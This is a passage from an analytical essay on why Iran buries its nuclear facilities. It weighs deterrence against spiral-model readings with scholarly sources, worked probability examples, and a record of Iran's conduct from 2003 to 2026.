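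President Obama based his own accusation on the plant's "size and configuration", which he called inconsistent with a peaceful program in the White House's *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009). The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power reactor but enough to produce material for roughly one bomb a year. In its prepared answers, the U.S. government also acknowledged that the plant might be for centrifuge research. FAS considered it too small to be of much use even to a weapons program, unless it was one of several hidden plants. Iran's explanation that the plant was a reserve fits its size better than Obama implied, because Natanz was feeding uranium into only about 4,000 centrifuges at the time.

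### From a protected plant to coercion

To coerce its neighbors with centrifuges inside a mountain, Iran would first have to enrich uranium to weapon grade, build a working device and persuade others that it might use it. In remarks that the Washington Institute collected, Ehud Barak, Israel's defense minister in 2011 and 2012, warned about the end of that process, when a nuclear Iran would be as untouchable as North Korea. He coined the term "zone of immunity" for the point after which a program is too well protected for a given attacker to stop. He thought Iran was approaching that point partly by spreading its program over more sites.

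Shashank Joshi examined the idea in *What is the zone of immunity?*, written in 2012 for the Royal United Services Institute in London. Fordow was an estimated 80 meters down, and there was almost no evidence that Iran was strengthening it further. If depth made it immune, it was no closer to immunity than it had been months earlier. Iran did have more centrifuges and a larger stock of uranium, which shortened the time it would need to make bomb material. But it would still need months, and inspectors could arrive at two hours' notice. After enriching the uranium, Iran would have needed another year or so to build a usable device. Joshi concluded that the zone was mainly a rhetorical device, which Israel used in part to persuade its allies to tighten sanctions.

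His reply depends on inspectors having regular access, which would probably give other governments months of warning of an attempt to make a bomb. Inspectors have never been inside Pickaxe Mountain, so the fear that Iran could use a protected hall to make a weapon before anyone reacted is much more reasonable there than it was at Fordow in 2012.

### Whether concessions reward digging

According to the Iran Times (2013), Obama said in December 2013 that Iran did not need an "underground, fortified facility like Fordo" for a peaceful program. The Forward's *Obama Takes Aim at Netanyahu's Position on Iran Deal* listed dismantling Fordow among Obama's red lines. The 2015 agreement still let Iran keep Fordow as a research center without uranium enrichment. Someone who holds the deterrence reading will conclude that Iran dug a secret plant, denied its purpose and was allowed to keep it. FDD complains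 that the world "tolerated the continued existence of this plant" and notes that Iran regularly threatened to restart enrichment there.

But exposure ended the secrecy of Fordow, which by FDD's account Iran had dug to make weapon-grade uranium without anyone knowing. The officials at the 2009 briefing claimed that exposure and inspection had set the weapons program back. Iran still had the tunnels, so it could have concluded that digging was only partly useful.

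A firm response did not clearly work better. The IAEA's board rebuked Iran over Fordow on November 27, 2009, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility* reported, and within days Iran announced ten more enrichment plants. FAS, which had been reluctant to infer deception from Fordow's timing, found it "getting harder and harder to give Iran the benefit of the doubt." But the announcement could also have been an angry reply to the rebuke.

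### Striking before the work is finished

The last step is to recommend a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. Barak told an Israeli security conference, "Those who say 'later' may find that later is too late" (Macintyre and Sengupta, 2012, *Israel calls for attack on Iran 'before it is too late'*). Israel did not attack that year. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu used much the same argument to justify the war that began in February 2026. He told Fox News that after the strikes of 2025, Iran had started building underground bunkers that would have made its missile and nuclear programs "immune within months" (Ynet, *Netanyahu*).

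By Netanyahu's account, Iran dug the new bunkers after the first attack, and the digging became the reason for the second. Supporters of the strikes can answer that an Iran determined to have a bomb would have kept digging anyway, and that each attack at least delays it. Gates said in 2009 that an attack would probably delay Iran by one to three years, but he thought force would achieve nothing else. He said Iran would give up nuclear weapons only if its government decided that they made it less safe.

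His estimate has held up fairly well. President Trump declared Iran's main enrichment sites "obliterated" in June 2025. Within days, a leaked American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, and the Pentagon then settled on one to two years (Croucher 2026, *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*). Sixteen months after the strikes, Trump was considering attacking Pickaxe Mountain, where American and Israeli officials believe Iran has since moved thousands of centrifuges.

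The advice to strike early also depends on the attacker knowing in time what the site is for. At the 2009 briefing, a reporter asked why the United States had not exposed Fordow sooner, since buried plants are harder to get rid of once they are finished. An official replied that such a site "could have multiple uses" at a very early stage, so the government had waited until it was undeniably a centrifuge plant. By then the halls were deep inside the mountain. Israel and the United States now face the same choice at Behjatabad, where, according to Cook, analysts expect the finished site to cover about 19 square miles. If they attack while the tunnels are still easy to wreck, they may bomb a missile base that they have mistaken for a nuclear plant.

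## Why burial is read as a fearful reply to threats

Netanyahu's case for attacking Iran in February 2026 can also serve as an argument for the spiral model. Business Today's *We struck because* (2026) quotes him as saying that if Israel had not acted against Iran's new bunkers, "no action could be taken in the future." But by his own account, Iran started building those bunkers only after Israel attacked it in June 2025.

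In the spiral reading, a state threatens or bombs a facility, and the owner, who still wants what the facility provides, builds the next one inside a mountain. The threatening state considers its threat justified and harmless to a state that behaves well, so it attributes the new tunnels to the owner's aims. It makes a harsher threat, and the owner digs deeper. Each round gives both governments more reason to distrust each other, even if neither wants a war. A successful strike may not end the process. Netanyahu said in June 2025 that he had kept his promise to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities, but in May 2026, after a second war had begun, he said there were still sites to neutralize, as Ynet's *Netanyahu 2025* (2026) pointed out.

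The spiral reading requires that threats made the owner dig deeper than it otherwise would have, but not that the owner is harmless. Iran could have wanted nuclear weapons and still fit this reading, as long as it wanted them only for safety.

### Why the rival overlooks its own part

Governments often fail to guess why a plant's owner is digging, even when they have just threatened to bomb the plant. Van Evera gives three explanations for this failure in a memo posted on MIT OpenCourseWare.

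Psychology offers one explanation for why leaders overlook fear as a rival's reason for burying its facilities. Leaders think their own conduct is milder than it is. When they do recognize it as harsh, they blame circumstances, chiefly the other side's behavior, and assume the other side knows this. A leader who believes all this will attribute a rival's tunnel to malice, or to a bluff that the rival will drop when challenged, rather than to fear. Within hours of an American attack on Fordow, Rubio asked why Iran would bury things in a mountain. The attack could not have caused Iran to dig there two decades earlier, but it was the kind of event an Iranian planner would have had in mind.

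Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, reviews experiments on the tendency to overlook situational pressures when explaining behavior. Americans tend to assume that a speaker believes a position even when the speaker was paid to argue for it. In another study, Americans used a person's past helpfulness to predict whether that person would help again and tended to disregard the situation, while Koreans considered both. Observers can similarly see the threats facing a state that buries its facilities and still ignore them when explaining why it digs. But Abbe also gives a reason to err toward suspicion, which is that mistaking a hostile group for a friendly one can do far more harm than the reverse.

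Patriotism is another explanation. Schoolbooks and politicians flatter the nation, so citizens do not learn how it has harmed other countries, and those countries' grievances look invented. An American who has learned that Iranians took American hostages in 1979, but not that the CIA helped overthrow Iran's prime minister in 1953, will find it hard to believe that Iran is afraid.

Covert action makes it harder for the public to see what a rival is reacting to. The New York Times' *Will Israel Attack Iran?* (2012) lists faulty parts, computer viruses and the killing of several nuclear scientists, for which Iran mostly blamed the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Israel had not officially admitted any role, so its citizens could easily see Iranian precautions as unprovoked. Any officials who ordered such operations had reason to know otherwise. But burying a facility doesn't protect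 against faulty parts or bombs attached to cars, so the sabotage explains Iran's fear better than its decision to dig.

The remaining explanation is that some leaders believe threatened states usually give in, whereas Van Evera thinks they more often resist. A leader who expects a rival to give in, and sees it digging instead, will conclude that the first threat was too mild. The belief that threatened states usually give in leads to a spiral only when it is false. In January 2012 Moshe Ya'alon, Israel's minister of strategic affairs, complained that the West was not doing enough and called for sanctions "that bite", with a credible military option as a last resort. He may have been right about Iran, which opened a direct secret channel to the United States the next year and accepted limits on its program in 2015.

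### Experiments in China and the United States

In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek (2024) used linked survey experiments in China and the United States to test whether ordinary people think as the security dilemma requires, seeing their own country's moves as defensive without realizing how the other side perceives them. The results fit the security dilemma, especially among Chinese respondents. Culture alone does not easily explain this pattern, since Abbe reports that East Asians generally pay more attention to circumstances than Americans do.

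Scholars have often recommended empathy as a remedy for spirals. In the experiments, however, taking the other side's perspective often shifted respondents' policy preferences toward escalation. This may be because people who consider their own country from a rival's point of view see how much the rival distrusts it, and prepare for the worst.

*How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (Bell and Quek 2025) reports parallel experiments run in the two countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. Respondents were prompted to consider factors that theorists expect to reduce such fears: the difference between offensive and defensive arms, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side frightens the other. None of these easily reduced the sense of threat. If that is true more widely, a public that already fears a rival will not be much reassured to hear that the rival's tunnels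 cannot be used to attack.

These experiments surveyed the public about relations between China and the United States, but ministers and generals decide whether to bomb a tunnel in Iran. Officials may not differ much from the public, however. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens and found that political scientists overstate the gap between them. In three experiments, he and other colleagues also found that groups are as prone as individuals to biases that favor hawkish choices, so a cabinet discussion may not correct these biases.

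### Spirals that need a mistake and spirals that do not

Correcting mistakes will stop a spiral only if mistakes are driving it. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera describes two types that come from blunders and one that does not. In one, leaders deliberately threaten a rival because they wrongly expect it to give in. The remedy is for them to learn that states resist more often than they submit. In the other, leaders injure a rival's interests without realizing it. During the Korean War in 1950, American forces advanced toward the Yalu River, on China's border, because the United States failed to see that China considered it vital to keep them away. For this blunder, Van Evera recommends studying the other side's interests and being honest about one's own past conduct.

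He calls the third type, which comes from the security dilemma, a tragedy. A state knows that a measure will threaten others and probably provoke them, but it sees no other way to be safe. To stop such a spiral, the two sides would have to change the situation itself, for instance by agreeing on limits that leave both less exposed.

A cycle in which threats lead to digging and digging leads to more threats could be any of these. Rubio's question suggests that he had not considered how American threats looked to Iran. Ehud Barak, the Israeli defense minister who coined the term "zone of immunity", had thought about Iran's reasons. He told The New York Times that Iran had reasons for wanting a bomb besides destroying Israel, and that a bomb would ensure its government's survival. But he also thought that a nuclear-armed Iran could shield Hezbollah from attack or occupy a Gulf state, and that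 Israel had to deal with the problem at once.

### The zone of immunity

In November 2011 Barak told CNN that in "probably three quarters" of a year nobody would be able to do anything practical about Iran's program. He argued that Iran was entering the zone of immunity by adding spare capacity and spreading the program over more sites "with many more hidden elements", as The Forward's *Iran Only Year Away From Bomb* reported. In January 2012 he warned at the Davos forum that tough sanctions might already be too late, according to AIJAC's *Israel and the Iranian nuclear issue* (2012).

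The deadline was different for each attacker. According to The New York Times, Israel estimated that Iran would be able to withstand an Israeli attack in about nine months and an American one in 15 months. The American defense secretary, Leon Panetta, told Barak that Israel could give Iran only "a black eye", while the United States could "deliver the knockout punch". *Restraining an Ally* (2018), a study of the dispute between the two governments, explains that once Israel's own chance had passed, it would have to rely on the United States to attack. Barak told President Obama that there were "no future contracts in statesmanship", since any leader would decide according to American interests when the time came.

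Burial can create a deadline whatever the builder intends, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the rival thinks the builder will try to make a bomb with probability q. The bomb would leave the rival worse off by B, and attacking the plant would leave it worse off by A. Suppose also that an attack would work and that the rival would notice in time if the builder rushed for a bomb.

- If the plant stays within reach, the rival can wait and attack only if the rush begins. Waiting costs q × A on average, which is less than A, so the rival should wait even if it thinks a bomb is very likely.
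- If the plant will soon be out of reach, waiting costs q × B. The rival does better to attack now whenever q is greater than A/B.

If a bomb would harm the rival ten times as much as carrying out an attack would, any suspicion above 10 percent justifies an attack. The rival acts on its estimate of the builder's plans, whatever those plans really are. A peaceful builder would have to bring that suspicion below 10 percent, which is difficult when nobody outside can see into its tunnels.

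A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, applied Barak's logic to Iran. American intelligence had treated an order from the Supreme Leader to build a weapon as a clear red line. If the United States accepted that fear of detection would keep him from ever giving a formal order, that line would disappear. Any attack would then hit a capability that might eventually lead to a weapon, not a weapons program.

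Reducing its uranium stock might not have helped Iran much either. In August 2012 it turned 38 percent of its more highly enriched uranium into fuel for a research reactor. Barak said this allowed Israel to consider delaying "the moment of truth" by eight to ten months. A columnist in The Jewish Press objected that Iran could still fortify and disperse its sites and was continuing to work on Fordow. By that reasoning, no concession on uranium would have been enough while Iran kept digging.

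The deadline turned out to be wrong, at least for the United States. Barak had said that after it passed, nobody, not even the Americans, could significantly delay the program with a limited strike. Thirteen years later the Americans bombed Fordow and, by most accounts, damaged it badly. In *Causes of War*, Van Evera lists shifts in relative power among five conditions that make war more likely, but he thinks such shifts are rare today and that leaders often see them where they do not exist.

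Some Israelis doubted that the deadline mattered. Israel believed its air force could set the program back three to five years, but Rafi Eitan, a Mossad veteran and former cabinet minister, put the delay at "not even three months", because Iran would quickly rebuild the tunnel entrances. If he was right, Israel had little to lose by letting the deadline pass without a strike.

The belief in a deadline could frighten Iran even though no attack came. Barak later described three occasions between 2010 and 2012 when plans for a strike fell through, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel abuzz over reports that attacks on Iran were planned, abandoned* (2015). *Restraining an Ally* argues that Israel deliberately made an attack seem imminent to get tougher action from the United States. In 2011 Netanyahu ordered the Mossad to prepare for a possible strike within 15 days. Its director, Tamir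 Pardo, later said he had doubted all along that the attack would happen, but that a prime minister could not give such an order just as a drill. Dan Meridor, the intelligence minister, also could not assume it was a show. If these two men could not be sure, Iranian planners had even more reason to take the threat seriously.

A deadline may also affect the attacker's judgment. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Joshua Kertzer found across four studies, including an experiment with time pressure, that intuitive thinking favors retaliation and the deterrence model, while careful analysis tends toward diplomacy. Officials with nine months to decide are under much less pressure than people in a timed experiment, but they may still deliberate less if they think their last chance is passing.

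### Osirak, Iraq and Libya

Iran could also learn from attacks on other countries' reactors. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, near Baghdad. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and the IAEA was inspecting the reactor. Iran had itself bombed the site in September 1980, early in the Iran-Iraq War. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in secret. Neither openness nor secrecy had protected the reactors, and both were above ground. The New York Times reported that Iran "learned the lessons of Iraq" and dispersed its nuclear installations across the country, but it did not quote any Iranian official on this.

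Iranian leaders have cited the fates of two other governments. Officials traced the passive-defense program to 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq, which turned out to have no active nuclear weapons program. Libya gave up its nuclear program that December in return for better relations with the West. In March 2011, days after Western aircraft began bombing Libyan forces, Khamenei contrasted Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, who had handed his nuclear equipment to the West, with Iran, which had kept its own. Rebels killed Gaddafi that October.

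Israel's strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor gave other governments a reason to put reactors and enrichment plants under rock. The later fates of the Iraqi and Libyan governments suggest that a government without a strong deterrent may not survive, and a tunnel deters little by itself. An Iranian official who learned from all three cases might want both a buried plant and a bomb. The spiral reading can therefore explain why Iran buried its facilities, but it gives Israel little reassurance about what was inside them.

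### Whether a frightened state would have accepted foreign fuel and inspection

Relying on imported fuel and open inspection would have been safe for Iran only if it could trust that foreign suppliers would deliver the fuel and that nobody would attack once it had given up its own plants. This is a reply to the main objection to the spiral reading, which is that imports and inspection would have protected a frightened Iran better than burying its facilities.

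Iran had reason to doubt both promises. In the 1990s Israel and the United States pressed Russia to cut its nuclear ties with Iran, and Russia let them know that it would do what it could to slow work on the reactor it was building there, according to The New York Times. Libya's experience gave Iran reason to doubt the second promise. Barak's remark to Obama applies even more to Iran than to Israel, because if Israel could not rely on what its closest ally promised to do in a year or two, Iran could hardly rely on its enemies. Rebuilding an enrichment industry would also take far longer than a new American president would need to change policy.

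Distrust is a better reason for keeping enrichment than for refusing wider inspection. A state that gives up its centrifuges depends on others from then on, but a state that admits inspectors can keep its plant and expel the inspectors if others break their promises. An attacker might have learned more about the layout of Iran's sites from wider access, but the location of Natanz had been public since 2002. Inspectors who could confirm that Iran had no hidden plants would also have weakened the case for bombing the one it had declared.

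## How to tell the two readings apart, and how to choose when one cannot

Both readings can explain why a state put a plant inside a mountain, so the tunnel alone does not show which is right. A government has to look for behavior that only one reading predicts, though it will tend to see what it already expects.

In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Jervis compared the problem to looking at a ball with one eye. A golf ball close by, a baseball farther off and a basketball farther still can all make the same image on the retina. He wrote that such cases are rare in ordinary vision but frequent in international relations, where two people can study the same evidence at length and still disagree. Explaining away an awkward fact is sometimes reasonable, since no theory fits everything, but it can also mean missing something important. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed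 to have moved, decided that this was unreasonable and crossed out an observation that could have led him to discover Neptune. Being right doesn't prove that someone weighed the evidence well, either. According to Jervis, Churchill did not examine each Nazi move with an open mind to see whether the appeasers could explain it better.

In his 1976 book, Jervis advises people debating policy to ask what the adversary could do that would count against their own view (quoted in Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*). For a state that buries its facilities, there are four obvious places to look for such evidence.

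| What to look at | What an aggressive state would do | What a fearful state would do |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of digging | Keep digging whatever others threaten or promise | Dig faster after threats and slow down after assurances it believes |
| Choice of what to bury | Bury mainly what it needs to attack or coerce others | Bury whatever it most fears losing, including civilian and defensive assets |
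| Inspection | Keep inspectors away from the capability itself | Let inspectors in if it thinks their findings will not help an attacker |
| Demands after a concession | Ask for more | Ask for the same or less |

The pace of digging is the most useful of these signs, because the two readings predict different things about it. But digging also causes threats, so a rise in both proves little unless it is clear which came first. Aggressive states also have reason to hurry under threat, since they want to finish before they are bombed. A slowdown after assurances is therefore better evidence of fear than a speedup after threats. A state that wants a protected hall so that it can coerce its neighbors gains nothing by stopping work in response to a promise not to bomb it, although it might pause to collect a reward or because the hall is finished. Iran has faced both threats and an agreement since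 2003, so its record allows the comparison.

What a state buries is weaker evidence of its intentions than it looks, because missiles in a tunnel suit both retaliation and a first strike. Buried defenses can also worry a rival, since a state that can shield itself from nuclear missiles takes away the other's ability to retaliate. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most missile defenses in 1972 for this reason.

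One can learn more from inspections by looking at exactly what the state refuses to show. A state that fears bombing might let inspectors count its centrifuges but refuse to give them drawings of the ventilation shafts. A state that is secretly making bomb material has to keep inspectors away from the centrifuges.

The deterrence model predicts that a state will demand more after a concession, but a state may also demand more because it never received what it was promised. The subject of the new demands helps distinguish the two. A frightened state would want further guarantees against attack, while a demand for a say in its neighbors' affairs suggests ambition. Even when an escalation begins with threats, an earlier concession may have led to it. In his memo on types of spirals, posted on MIT OpenCourseWare, Van Evera notes that appeasement can start a spiral if it persuades the other side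 that the appeaser is a coward, and that the two models overlap here.

Some of the best evidence of a rival's intentions may have nothing to do with tunnels. One theory, which the political scientist Yarhi-Milo contrasts with her own "selective attention thesis", holds that observers judge intentions by actions that require a sacrifice, other than building up military power. Examples include withdrawing from a foreign intervention or joining a binding international organization. If Iran withdrew its support from Hezbollah, that would be hard to explain as a trick to protect a centrifuge hall.

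### Van Evera's conditions

These observations help identify which kind of rival a state faces. In his memo on the two models, also on MIT OpenCourseWare, Van Evera addresses the more practical question of when firmness or conciliation works better. He gives four conditions, and for two of them the rival's opinion of itself matters as much as the facts.

- **Aggression.** An aggressor has large aims beyond those it declares. It usually knows this and assumes that others know it too, so it takes any concession for weakness. Firmness is safest against such a state. But some aggressors do not know what they are. Van Evera's example is Germany under Kaiser Wilhelm II, the type of state that forgets each act of aggression as soon as it has finished committing it. It would experience firmness as an unprovoked attack, so conciliation may be safer.
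- **Legitimacy.** Giving in to an illegitimate claim sets a wider precedent than giving in to a fair one, so the rival infers more weakness from it. If the rival sincerely believes its illegitimate claim is fair, however, refusing becomes more dangerous.
- **Strength.** A strong state is likely to conclude that its threats produced the concession. A weak one is less likely to flatter itself in this way, which makes it safer to conciliate.
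- **Whether gains add up.** Some concessions give the rival resources with which to take more, and it may then widen its aims because it can.

For a buried facility, the conditions can easily conflict. Iran is much weaker than the United States and has described protecting its nuclear sites as a sovereign right, both of which favor conciliation if Iran believes what it says. But enriched uranium accumulates, and a tunnel remains once it is built. By the last condition, letting a state complete its tunnel is riskier than easing sanctions on it, because a government can reimpose sanctions. Van Evera does not say how to weigh the conditions against each other.

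### States that are both greedy and insecure

Neither model covers a rival that is both greedy and insecure, a type that may be common. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, separates two questions that the models combine: whether a state is greedy, meaning that it wants to expand for reasons other than safety, and whether it is insecure. The spiral model describes an insecure state that is not greedy. The deterrence model describes a greedy state that is secure because it knows its opponent won't attack it unprovoked. Threats therefore can't frighten it into behaving worse.

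Glaser's main addition is the state that is both greedy and insecure. He treats each trait as a matter of degree, so a rival might be very insecure and only mildly greedy. Each trait can also strengthen the other. A state that is bad at judging its own conduct may excuse an expansionist policy as self-defense and come to believe the excuse. When other countries then form an alliance against it, it does not see that it provoked them and becomes more insecure.

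Glaser returned to such mixed states in *Fear Factor* (2024), an article for Foreign Affairs. A mixed state will behave aggressively even if it is certain that its opponent wants only security, and also when it feels threatened. Restraint alone tempts it, but a stronger deterrent may frighten it and make it harder to deter. Glaser thinks Russia may be such a state. On this reading, Russia had designs on Ukraine before NATO moved toward admitting it, and the prospect of NATO's expansion then gave Russia another reason to invade. NATO held out the possibility of membership but did not grant it, which Glaser calls "the worst of both worlds", because it may have alarmed Russia without protecting Ukraine. The equivalent mistake with a buried plant would be to make threats that drive the owner to dig but are not credible enough to make the owner stop.

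Glaser's distinction also changes how to read the evidence. He argues that historians who find that Germany wanted war in 1914 have not refuted the spiral model unless they also show that insecurity was not the reason. Likewise, evidence that Iran dug Fordow to make weapon-grade uranium does not refute the spiral reading unless it also shows that Iran's reason was something other than insecurity.

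### Why an unbiased observer also grows suspicious

Van Evera traces spirals to errors of judgment, such as leaders' failure to see how threatening they look. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, asks whether suspicion would still grow if nobody made such errors. In his model, each of two states is either greedy or a security seeker. Neither knows which the other is, or what the other believes about it. Before the game starts, each receives private intelligence about its opponent, which is sometimes wrong. A security seeker that receives good news is trusting, and one that receives bad news is fearful. In the first of two rounds, the states choose whether to build arms. In the second, having seen each other's choices, they can only decide whether to attack. Kydd gives the first striker an advantage, because otherwise two security seekers would have no reason to fight.

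In the outcome that produces a spiral, fearful security seekers and greedy states build, but trusting security seekers do not. An observer who sees a buildup can therefore rule out a trusting security seeker and is right to think the builder is more likely to be greedy, even though it may only be afraid. Bias can increase this suspicion but is not needed to produce it.

Kydd also finds that, under some conditions, security seekers hold back to show that they are harmless, especially if they are weak or would suffer greatly from an arms race or a war. Iran could still be a security seeker even though it is fairly weak and digs, because Kydd's states are choosing whether to build arms, and burial adds no means of attack. Burial is also most useful to a state that cannot defend its airspace, so a weak state gives up more by not digging than by not buying bombers.

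A gesture is convincing only if a greedy state would be reluctant to copy it. Kydd concludes that the gesture has to carry a moderate risk, because a greedy state will copy one that carries no risk and a state that only wants security won't dare make one that is too dangerous. A guided tour of one empty hall proves almost nothing, while unannounced visits to every hall would prove a good deal. Dismantling all air defenses would prove even more, but no frightened government would agree to it.

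Later work has added other ways conflict can start when neither side has hostile aims. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) covers the spiral and deterrence models in one analysis and allows states to observe each other's actions imperfectly, as they must when facilities are buried. It also covers a repeated version of the spiral model, in which states gradually learn about each other but can still fall into spirals, traps or cycles of conflict.

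### An invented example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much an observer's own threats can matter. Suppose that of every 100 states like the rival, 30 are aggressive and 70 are mainly afraid. An aggressive state buries its facilities with probability 0.8, whether or not anyone has threatened it. A fearful state does so with probability 0.2 if nobody has threatened it and 0.7 if somebody has.

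Suppose also that the observer loses 40 units if it is firm toward a fearful state, 60 if it is conciliatory toward an aggressive state, and nothing if it chooses the right policy. If p is the chance that the rival is aggressive, the average loss is 40 × (1 − p) from firmness and 60 × p from conciliation. Firmness is the better choice when p is greater than 40/(40 + 60), or 0.4.

| | Nobody has threatened the rival | The observer has threatened the rival |
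|---|---|---|
| Aggressive states that dig, out of 30 | 24 | 24 |
| Fearful states that dig, out of 70 | 14 | 49 |
| Chance that a digging state is aggressive | 24/38, about 0.63 | 24/73, about 0.33 |
| Average cost of firmness | 15 | 27 |
| Average cost of conciliation | 38 | 20 |
| Better policy | Firmness | Conciliation |

The two columns differ only in whether the observer had already threatened the rival, and that difference reverses the answer. The tunnel, the observer's prior opinion of the rival and the harm a mistake would do are the same in both. Without threats, seeing the tunnel raises the observer's estimate of the chance that the rival has aggressive aims from 0.30 to 0.63. After threats, the estimate rises only to 0.33, because nearly every rival digs when threatened, which makes the tunnel much weaker evidence of its aims.

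An observer that overlooks its own threats, as governments tend to, will use the left-hand column when it should use the right-hand one. It will choose firmness, with an average loss of 27, over conciliation, with an average loss of 20. An observer without this bias would still grow slightly more suspicious, as in Kydd's model, but not enough to change its policy.

With these numbers, earlier threats reverse the choice only for an observer who initially put the chance of aggressive aims between about 0.14 and 0.37. An observer who started at 0.5 would choose firmness with or without the threats, and one who started at 0.1 would choose conciliation. The calculation is therefore of little use to governments that are already fairly sure about a rival.

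### Where the example breaks down

The calculation's weakest part is the harm assigned to each mistake. Nobody can measure it, and people who disagree about the rival usually disagree about it too. If wrongful conciliation has a harm of 100 because it ends in a nuclear-armed aggressor, the threshold falls to 0.29 and firmness is right even after threats. If wrongful firmness has a harm of 120 because it ends in a needless war, the threshold rises to 0.67 and conciliation is right even without threats. Two officials can therefore accept the same 0.33 and recommend opposite policies. They should then argue about the harm from each mistake, since more satellite images won't resolve their disagreement.

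The probabilities are also uncertain, though one doubtful assumption makes little difference. Threats might well make aggressive states dig more often, but even if all 30 dug, the chance of aggressive aims would be 30/79, or 0.38, still just under the threshold.

Mixed motives are a more serious problem for the example, which treats every rival as either greedy or insecure and leaves out states that are both. Firmness toward such a state is partly right and partly wrong, so the resulting loss can't simply be set at 40 or zero. Domsalla quotes Jervis's advice to estimate how the rival will respond if one has misjudged it, and Glaser points out that allowing for such a misjudgment can lead to the same policy as believing that the rival is both greedy and insecure.

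Firmness can also change the rival's aims, which the example assumes are fixed. Glaser argues that foreign pressure often works by shifting power between factions within the other government, without changing any individual's mind. Suppose that threats put hard-liners in charge of 10 of the 70 fearful states and turn them aggressive. Now 32 of the 40 aggressive states dig, as do 42 of the 60 fearful ones. The chance that a digging state is aggressive becomes 32/74, or 0.43, and firmness is the better policy again, but only because the observer's own threats helped make more states aggressive.

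### Policies that limit the loss either way

When the evidence leaves a government near the threshold, it can look for a policy that does tolerably well whichever reading is right. Usually, the government threatens severe punishment if the rival uses the buried capability in a specified way, such as enriching uranium to weapon grade or expelling inspectors, and promises not to attack the site or the rival's leaders as long as the rival refrains. This gives a fearful state the safety it was digging for, while an aggressive state can keep its tunnel but faces punishment if it uses what is inside in a prohibited way.

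In the invented example, suppose such a policy leads to a loss of 20 against an aggressive state, which keeps a protected plant, and 15 against a fearful one, which still resents the threat. When the chance of aggressive aims is at the threshold of 0.4, firmness and conciliation each lead to an average loss of 24, and the combination leads to 17. The combination has the smallest average loss of the three policies whenever that chance is between about 0.27 and 0.56. Above that range, plain firmness is better, so an observer that had made no threats and saw a tunnel (0.63) should still be firm. If poor execution raised the combination's losses to 30 and 25, it would never be the best choice.

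Burial makes it harder to enforce a red line on how the rival uses a facility. The government has to be able to see whether the rival has crossed the line, which for an enrichment hall means having inspectors or cameras inside. It also has to threaten something the rival can't bury, such as its ports or oil exports.

Governments can limit the harm from misreading a rival by making concessions in small, reversible steps. Jervis argued in 1978 that cooperation is more likely when a state loses little if it is exploited. Easing one sanction in return for one round of inspections risks much less than lifting them all in return for a promise. Glaser favors defensive strategies and negotiated limits for similar reasons. His example is missiles with several nuclear warheads, which both the United States and the Soviet Union deployed in search of security. Each country's deployment made the other's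 land-based missiles more vulnerable, and he thinks an agreement in the 1970s to ban these weapons would have left the United States safer.

The assurance is harder to get right than the threat. Pauly (2024) argues in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* that even severe and credible threats can fail if the target doubts that obeying will spare it. A state that expects to be bombed whatever it does has no reason to stop digging. In *The Art of Coercion*, which covers South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, Pauly adds that whatever makes a threat more believable makes the promise not to carry it out less believable. He finds that strong states get their way through coercion only about a third of the time.

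To make the promise believable, a government would have to give up something it needs for an attack, or stake something it would lose by breaking its word, while keeping enough force to defend the line on use. It would also have to restrain its allies, because a promise from Washington would do little to reassure Iran if Israel were free to strike. Iran's new leaders have a personal reason to doubt any such promise after the American and Israeli strikes that killed Khamenei, which Brown University (2026) discussed with Pauly that March.

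## What Iran did under pressure and under agreement, 2003 to 2026

Since 2003, other governments have exposed, sanctioned, sabotaged and bombed Iran's nuclear program, and for a few years they also kept an agreement with Iran. Iran's responses are the best evidence of whether the spiral or the deterrence model fits it, though six episodes in one country are a small sample.

| Episode | Spiral model expects | Deterrence model expects | What Iran did |
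|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure and the invasion of Iraq, 2002–03 | Defiance, more digging | Retreat | Halted weapons work and suspended enrichment |
| Nuclear agreement, 2015 | Less digging, limits kept | Evasion, new demands | Kept the enrichment limits but went on tunneling for missiles |
| US withdrawal, 2018 | Retaliation | Retreat | Waited a year, then restarted Fordow |
| Sabotage, 2020–21 | Deeper rebuilding | Retreat | Began Pickaxe Mountain and enriched to 60 percent |
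| Strikes of June 2025 | Deeper rebuilding, more secrecy | Retreat | Left bombed plants idle, hardened other sites and shut inspectors out |
| War and truce, 2026 | More digging in war, less in the truce | Retreat in war, cheating in the truce | Kept building in both |

Supporters of either model can explain away a failed prediction. Deterrence supporters can say the threat was too weak if Iran does not retreat, and spiral supporters can say Iran did not believe the assurance if it does not relax. The details of each episode therefore matter more than the number of rows that fit each model.

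### The halts of 2003

An Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. By the following spring, inspectors were visiting the plant and American troops were in Baghdad. In October 2003, Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and give inspectors wider access. Around the same time, it stopped the Amad Plan, its secret program to build nuclear weapons.

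The National Intelligence Estimate of 2007, a joint judgment by the American intelligence agencies, concluded with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons program in the fall of 2003. It attributed the halt mainly to the international scrutiny and pressure that followed the exposure of Iran's undeclared nuclear work, and inferred from this that Iran weighs benefits against harms rather than rushing toward a bomb whatever the consequences. This is the clearest success for the deterrence model in the record, because Iran retreated when it was under more threat than at any time since the 1980s.

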